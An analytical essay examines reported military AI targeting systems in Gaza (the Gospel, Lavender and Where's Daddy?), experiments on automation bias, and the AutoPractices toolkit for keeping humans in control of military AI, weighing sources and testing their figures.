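The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes it as software that combines estimates from hundreds of algorithms. One of them searches years of satellite photographs for signs of a buried rocket launcher. Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. In November 2023 the IDF announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

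### What six officers described

The main account of how officers used Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Four of them said Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred and found that the program was right about 90% of the time. They said the army then allowed officers, about two weeks into the war, to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

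One officer, called B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target to confirm that it was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He could often tell from a recording of the person's voice. A separate program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, where the air force could bomb him. Two officers said they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant. For a battalion or brigade commander, the army had several times authorised killing more than 100.

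The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports the same six interviews, so it does not confirm them independently. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 named none of its sources, and said it could not verify their claims.

The officers' accounts also differ on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said the army approved Lavender's lists after about two weeks and added tens of thousands of names to the tracking programs some weeks later. The figure of 37,000 therefore counts proposed targets, and nobody has published how many of them the air force attacked.

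The 90% figure is doubtful too. The Guardian reports that American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Even if the list of 37,000 people included all 30,000 members on the higher estimate, the other 7,000, or 19%, would not have belonged, rather than the 10% that the figure implies. This comparison is rough, because the list may also have covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad and the estimates may have been too low. B. also said that officers lowered the threshold on days with too few targets, and that the program then sometimes proposed police officers and civil defence workers. An accuracy rate measured at a higher threshold would not apply on those days.

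### The army's answer and later reporting

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using artificial intelligence to predict whether a person is a terrorist. The IDF (2024) described its procedures in a longer statement, last updated in October 2026. Under these procedures, an analyst must independently examine each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the civilian harm expected from that attack. Neither program may be the sole basis for identifying a target, and the IDF says it is "completely false" that they select targets autonomously.

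The denial that the army uses prediction is hard to believe. According to Human Rights Watch, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation in February 2023 about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool rated people by their suspected association with militants, and Human Rights Watch thinks it was Lavender or a closely related system.

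The IDF and the officers also disagree about review, but the IDF describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that both accounts may be accurate. On Elliott's reading, engineers built the programs to help analysts, and officers began using them to validate targets in the first weeks of the war. Outsiders could check this if the IDF published how long analysts spent on each proposal and how many they rejected.

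The Post's investigation, based on accounts from more than a dozen people and some documents, partly supports the six officers. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. Two people told the Post that the army cut this to one when the war began, and another said that at certain times soldiers had to confirm only that the target was male. But the Post reports that vetting took from three minutes to five hours, so B.'s figure of 20 seconds does not apply to every case.

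The evidence is strongest for the limit on civilian deaths. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times article, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October allowed officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said it had followed the law, according to Country News. Because the limit was set by an explicit order, the routine of quick target approval explains only part of the harm. Under a limit of 15 civilian deaths per attack, for example, officers could kill 1,500 civilians in 100 attacks without breaking the rule.

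Officers also relied on software to estimate how many civilians were present. One soldier told the Post about a program that compared the number of mobile phones in a district with its usual population. A building passed this check if its estimated occupancy was 25% or less. A building with 40 residents could therefore pass with ten people at home, or more if some were children without phones.

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). A Guardian editorial, translated in Internazionale's *Perché Naza spaventa Israele* (2026), says that Israeli leaders call the film an invention and that politicians reject any independent assessment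 of the army's conduct. The film adds witnesses to Abraham's original investigation. But the Post and the Times offer a better check on his reporting, because he made the film himself and the Guardian produced it. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. They rely on journalists for much of what they know about Lavender, so their conclusion depends on the accuracy of that reporting.

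### What an officer could check

The Post says that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. If they had divided 37,000 proposals equally, each would have received about 123. The table shows how long the work would have taken at the shortest and longest vetting times the Post reported and, for comparison, at half an hour.

| Time per proposal | Total work | Work for each of 300 people |
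|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 6 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 62 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours |

An officer can listen to a voice in 20 seconds, but cannot read a file, find out who now uses a phone or look for a second source in that time. At the reported error rate, the list would have included about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Even a perfect voice check would have missed these mistakes, because the new user was also male.

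B. also said he handled dozens of targets a day. Sixty checks of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. He must have had other work, but in a 12-hour shift he could probably have spent longer on each person. This suggests that the checks were short partly because of habit or instruction.

Elliott makes a similar calculation for the army's lawyers. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in about 100 hours, or 36 an hour. If ten lawyers were on duty, a figure he considers generous, each had about 17 minutes per target. Elliott doubts that they could have reviewed the targets diligently. In a comment on the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that not every file needs a lawyer and that well-trained staff can apply the law themselves. He is right that a lack of lawyers does not prove a lack of review, but his reply depends on other staff checking the targets, and the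 six officers said such checking had largely stopped.

Their testimony partly supports Bode and Huelss's argument that routines create norms. B. recalled that officers at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but later checked only that the target was a man. He said the statistical approach "sets you to a certain norm and standard". But the army had authorised this way of working after testing a sample, so the standard did not come from habit alone. B. also said he had "zero added value as a human", which suggests that an officer could follow the routine without believing it amounted to control.

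If the testimony is accurate, the conduct it describes clearly breached the IDF's written procedures, which require an independent examination of every target. The same conduct would not have breached a treaty that required only a person's approval.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias could explain why officers stopped looking for mistakes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the best informed. If soldiers respond similarly, a short course on a program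 could make them trust it more without teaching them when to doubt it. The Post's source said that some of the soldiers who attacked without corroborating Lavender's predictions were poorly trained to use the technology.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments, with several hundred participants in all, for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided whether a given image showed an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to attack. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, which made them considerably less accurate.

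The robot's advice was random, so its competence cannot explain why following it was harmful. But participants did not know this, and a person who has barely seen an image may reasonably accept a second opinion. Unlike the participants, an intelligence analyst can also open a file and look for more evidence. The two experiments show that people readily defer to a machine when unsure, but not how often trained officers do so with real targets.

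### Whether better procedures could restore review

The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that the problem goes deeper than a bias that training might correct. She criticises the common view that technology is a neutral tool whose user remains fully in charge. In her account, people and technical systems shape each other's part in a decision. As software processes more data faster, operators depend more on an interface that directs their attention and limits the actions they can consider. They learn to reason in terms of speed and optimisation, and have less room for moral judgement.

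Hälterlein and Weber, in *“Meaningful Human Control” and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, likewise argue that people and learning machines constantly adjust to each other, so their actions must be understood together. They analyse a screenshot from the Ethical AI Demonstrator, a prototype connected with a planned European combat aircraft system, and conclude that effective human control requires armed forces to give up the speed that automation brings. Because a screenshot shows only what an operator would see, it is not evidence of how operators behave after months of use.

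The reports from Gaza contain better examples of mutual influence between people and software. A source who had worked with Lavender's data team said that its training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. People had taught the program a broad idea of a militant, and officers received the resulting lists as findings. When commanders demanded more targets, officers lowered the threshold, and more people counted as militants. B. put more trust in the statistics than in a grieving soldier and said that the machine's coldness "made it easier". Goodfriend (2026), in *“NAZA” and Israel’s History of Automated Warfare*, sees a wider pattern in which "once-abhorred practices become routine" as such technologies become ordinary military instruments.

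Defenders of decision-support systems can reply that these are management failures. The army required two sources before the war and could do so again. Elliott himself thinks the programs could be a useful starting point if enough analysts investigated each suggestion.

The figures support this reply. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites the army's announcement that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Reviewing each target for five hours would have taken about 180 people working 12-hour shifts, and the target centre had about 300. Although some of the 300 had other duties and the pace of attacks varied, the army could probably have examined the targets it struck much more carefully than B. described. One of the officers defended the short check as a choice, saying that a junior militant was not worth the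 "manpower and time".

Better interfaces might also help. According to the Post, analysts could view the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. The software could mark every target that depends on a prediction and hold it until an analyst enters separate evidence.

As in planned air strikes, a second check helps only if it draws on different evidence. An analyst who relied on the same phone records as Lavender would probably confirm most of its mistakes. Schwarz's argument is most persuasive here, because extra time does little to help reviewers who see only what the system has selected for them. The argument does not show that review is impossible, since an analyst can still seek evidence from elsewhere.

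Hälterlein and Weber's more limited conclusion, that real review is possible but slows targeting, is therefore better supported. Commanders in Gaza were unwilling to accept that delay. Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200, had written before the war that people were a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reportedly told the meeting that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly said, "I don't care about targets."

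## The AutoPractices toolkit: writing good routines down

The officers' accounts from Gaza describe routines that fell far short of the army's written procedures. AutoPractices, a project at the University of Southern Denmark, tried to bring written standards and routines closer together. Bode led it from June 2024 to December 2025 with funding from the European Research Council. Her team asked experts which ways of developing and using military AI keep people in control, and published the answers as a guide.

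### Human control as an emerging norm

The project builds on Bode's argument that operating routines create norms. In her 2025 policy note, Bode distinguishes legal norms, which range from treaties to voluntary declarations, from social norms, which are usually implicit. She thinks human control is becoming both a legal and a social norm. Governments have endorsed it in several non-binding texts, and she finds an implicit basis for it in existing law on accountability. The standard for how much control is enough is still a social norm, and she thinks operating routines have set it low.

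The loitering munitions for use against people that Bode examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A range of 50 kilometres in every direction covers about 7,850 square kilometres, so the person who launches the munition may have little idea where it will strike. With decision-support systems, Bode worries about automation bias and action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting.

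Her evidence on decision-support systems is the weakest part of the note. Public reporting covers only a few cases, mainly the American Maven program and software used in Ukraine and Gaza, and she treats them as representative. Journalists are more likely to investigate software that has caused alarm, so the typical program may leave people more control than these cases suggest.

If routines lowered the standard without anyone intending it, people might raise it by deliberately changing their routines. AutoPractices set out to help them do so.

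### Who chose the practices

Forty-nine people answered a survey, gave an interview or attended a workshop. The team invited them for their expertise in politics and ethics, technology, law, military affairs or civil society. They did not all agree about control. The participants included Wood, who defends weapons that nobody supervises after launch, and Holland Michel, who wants operators to pay close attention to each approval.

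The survey had eight open questions. In one, the researchers asked for three activities that help people keep control across a system's life, and in another, they asked for three that harm it. They grouped the survey and interview answers by theme and published the result in September 2025 as the AutoPractices Project's *Map of Practices*. A researcher from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) contributed to the work.

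The map has eight themes, including training, testing and the possibility of human intervention. It also separates technical practices, such as cybersecurity, from policy practices, such as limits on use, and procedural ones, such as rules of engagement. Some of its proposals are more concrete than those in the final guide. One participant suggested contracts that let an armed force demand free modifications if a system drifts from its original design and human control weakens. Another proposal is to limit the speed of decisions, with an exception for fast incoming threats that would again cover a ship's anti-missile gun.

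At two workshops in May and June 2025, participants discussed a draft of the map and worked through a scenario about a swarm of underwater drones. In one task, they chose how to handle an object that the swarm did not recognise. The operator could teach the swarm on the spot that the object was harmless, after which the drones would never flag it again, or any such change could wait for a new round of tests. The 21 participants later commented on a draft of the final guide, the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), which the team calls a toolkit.

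This was a good way to collect ideas from several professions, but it could not show that the ideas work, because nobody compared crews that followed a practice with crews that did not. The team also does not report how many participants supported each practice, so readers cannot tell whether an idea came from one person or forty. The toolkit's "best practices" are therefore expert recommendations that still need testing.

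### The nine stages

The toolkit contains 54 sets of practices. Forty-nine belong to particular stages in the nine-stage life cycle of a military AI system, and five apply throughout. The team took the stages from a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering body.

The practices should strengthen "human agency", which the team defines as the ability to understand a system and foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. The table gives one of the more concrete practices for each stage.

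| Stage | Practice | What it should protect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before development | State where, when and against what the force may use the system | Users' ability to predict what it will do |
| 2. Research and development | Record gaps and biases in the training data, and make sure people read the record | Knowledge of where the software is likely to fail |
| 3. Procurement | Check the product against the buyer's original objectives | The limits set at stage 1, against the vendor's priorities |
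| 4. Testing | Bring in independent auditors, who also test whether users understand the display | Users' ability to make lawful decisions with the system |
| 5. Training | Practise checking the system's output against other sources | Operators' own judgement and skill |
| 6. Political and strategic decisions | Explain to political leaders what the system cannot do | The choice not to use AI for a task |
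| 7 and 8. Command and use in combat | Log the targeting process, and keep ways to slow, override or switch off the system | The ability to intervene, and to learn afterwards what happened |
| 9. Review or retirement | Test the system again after an update | Accurate knowledge of the system as it now works |

The toolkit concentrates on the early stages, with eleven practices for the period before development and only six for command and use in combat combined. The team has a sound reason for this emphasis, since a commander cannot use an off switch that engineers did not build.

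The balance among the three abilities is harder to defend. The team classifies 42 of the 54 practices as helping people understand the system and 41 as helping them deliberate, but only 27 as helping them act. It lists none of the seven training-stage practices as helping people act, although one includes teaching operators how to intervene. The officer in the invented missile battery could understand the radar software perfectly and still have only twelve seconds to respond.

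### Inspecting a drone

Suppose an armed force has bought the drone that circles over a town and recognises vehicles. The force says it follows the toolkit, and a reviewer with access to the force's files and crews could check much of this claim. The details below are invented.

The reviewer starts with the concept of operations, the document that describes how the force intends to use the drone. It allows attacks on armoured vehicles in one evacuated district, for at most two hours per flight. It also sets a risk threshold, under which the software may mistake no more than one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for an armoured one. The reviewer can check the flight records against the limits on place and time.

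The reviewer next reads the record of the training data. Most of the pictures show dry landscapes in summer, so the software may do badly in snow. The reviewer checks that the operators' instructions mention this, then asks an operator in which weather the drone is least reliable. If the operator does not know, the record has not helped the people who need it. The purchase contract should repeat the limits on use and specify who pays for changes if the software no longer meets them.

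The test report has to support the risk threshold. If testers showed the software 500 civilian vehicles and it made no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about one in 167. They would need about 30,000 vehicles without a mistake to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. Both figures assume that the test vehicles resemble those in the town and that errors are independent. A statement that testers "found no errors" is therefore of little use unless the report also gives the number of vehicles tested.

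For training, the reviewer reads the marking sheets. If instructors take off points for a late approval but not for accepting a false label, they are teaching trainees to value speed over accuracy. For the political stage, the reviewer checks what officials told the minister before the first deployment, including whether they mentioned snow and the risk of escalation.

Combat logs show the most about the actual routine. They could record the image, the time between the software's suggestion and the approval, and any other source the operator opened. If operators approved 58 of 60 targets within five seconds and opened a second source only twice, the routine is a quick glance, even if the instructions require a cross-check. Finally, the reviewer compares software versions. If the drone flew with version 9 and the latest test report covers version 7, nobody has tested the software that chose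 the targets.

Approval times, sources consulted and overrides all leave traces, so an unstated routine can become at least partly visible. But a log cannot show whether an operator who opened a second image studied it or had doubts. The team suggests "black boxes", like those on airliners, that would also collect accounts from the people involved. These would help, but crews may hide their doubts if their superiors read the accounts. According to the map, record-keeping should not turn into extensive surveillance of staff.

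### How the toolkit differs from a treaty and from habit

The team states that the toolkit's practices, unlike treaty rules, are not legal obligations. Each organisation chooses priorities that suit its resources and circumstances. Two forces could both follow the toolkit even if one tolerated a hundred times as many vehicles being mistaken for targets as the other. A force could also adopt every practice for a weapon that targets people, a type of weapon the ICRC wants to prohibit.

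The toolkit is more useful than a treaty for deciding who should do what. The December 2025 Geneva draft on autonomous weapons called for testing and training by states. The toolkit divides this work among designers, buyers, testers, instructors and commanders. It also covers decision-support systems, which the draft did not address directly.

The toolkit requires somebody to choose a standard of control before crews settle on whatever they find workable, and a reviewer can then compare the crews' conduct with that standard. Once a practice is published, people can argue about it. Crews may still develop a new unwritten routine around it, such as opening the second image and closing it at once.

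The team calls its approach "bottom-up" because it starts from the work of practitioners rather than from principles that states have agreed on. This is only partly accurate, because the team consulted invited experts and did not watch crews at work, and the eleven practices at the first stage are mainly for political and strategic decision-makers.

### Whether armed forces would follow it

The team argues that human agency also serves military aims, because unreliable software can make an operation fail. Defence organisations already apply many of the practices to other equipment. This is a good reason to expect better tests and data records, which commanders want anyway. Armed forces have less reason to adopt practices that slow them down, such as having several operators review a target.

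The toolkit relies on people acting in good faith, and the team acknowledges that organisations which prize speed may neglect important practices. The toolkit also does not cover how poorer armed forces could pay for the work. Voluntary guidance is therefore most likely to help a force that wants to keep control but does not know how, and will do little to restrain one that prefers speed.

A willing armed force may still produce only paperwork. The team warns that documentation does not reduce risk by itself, and that testers may treat legal and ethical questions as a checklist "instrumentalised in support of delivery", which they fill in to get the product out. Yet the team also recommends checklists at the first stage. That is consistent with the warning if a bad answer can stop the project, and the team does say that testing may lead to a decision not to deploy the system.

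One way to detect empty paperwork is to check whether the log contains fewer errors than expected. Suppose the drone makes 300 flights and passes 200 civilian vehicles on each. If the software mislabels one vehicle in 10,000, it should produce about six false labels among the 60,000 vehicles, and the chance of none is only about one in 400. If the log contains no false labels, the operators have probably missed some or failed to report them. The map recommends a culture in which people can report mistakes "without restraint", and such a log would be a sign that the force lacks one.

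### What outsiders could check

Most of the evidence in the drone example would be secret. The toolkit calls for independent audits, but mainly so that buyers do not rely on vendors' claims or allies' tests, so an auditor employed by the defence ministry might count as independent. The comparison with airliners' black boxes is incomplete because flight recorders help make aviation safer partly through examination by investigators from outside the airline, and the toolkit does not name any outside body that should see a weapon's records.

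A government could let parliamentary inspectors with security clearance read the logs. It could also publish summary figures, such as the share of software recommendations that operators rejected and the number of updates that testers examined. A low share of rejections could mean either good software or careless operators, but inspectors could investigate a sudden change.

### Guidance and the demand for binding law

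The AutoPractices team describes its work as complementary to international rules and did not expect detailed rules soon. Events have supported that forecast. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report of the November 2026 Review Conference. Guidance that does not need consensus can reach armed forces while the talks continue.

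Governments that oppose a treaty could still cite the toolkit as proof that voluntary measures are enough. Bode's finding that some delegates praise existing weapons is a reason to worry about this. The report on her earlier project, AutoNorms, in the European Union's research database CORDIS uses the phrase "best practices" to describe such praise, and the same phrase appears in the new toolkit's subtitle.

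Campaigners also have reason to reject guidance as a substitute for a binding instrument, because voluntary practices cannot protect civilians from a government that declines to adopt them. Løvold quotes Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, who said that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk.

The toolkit strengthens the case for binding law more than it weakens it. It contains practices that inspectors could verify, such as logging the targeting process and testing again after an update, which weakens the common objection that nobody could verify human control under a treaty. States could make these practices compulsory, and a government that says it already follows them would have to explain why it refuses to commit to them.

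Uptake so far seems limited to diplomacy and research. In June 2026, Bode (2026) presented two of the toolkit's ideas at a UN meeting on military AI in Geneva: giving users ways to challenge a system's output and report problems to its developers, and keeping consistent records. The toolkit also appears in the references of *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), a paper about AI agents, which can act without direct human guidance. The AutoPractices team expects such agents to require changes to some of its practices.

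The project's final report on CORDIS treats changed conduct as a long-term goal and does not name any armed force that has adopted the toolkit. A force that adopted it could test whether it helps by comparing how long operators spend on each target, and how many false labels they catch, before and after adoption.
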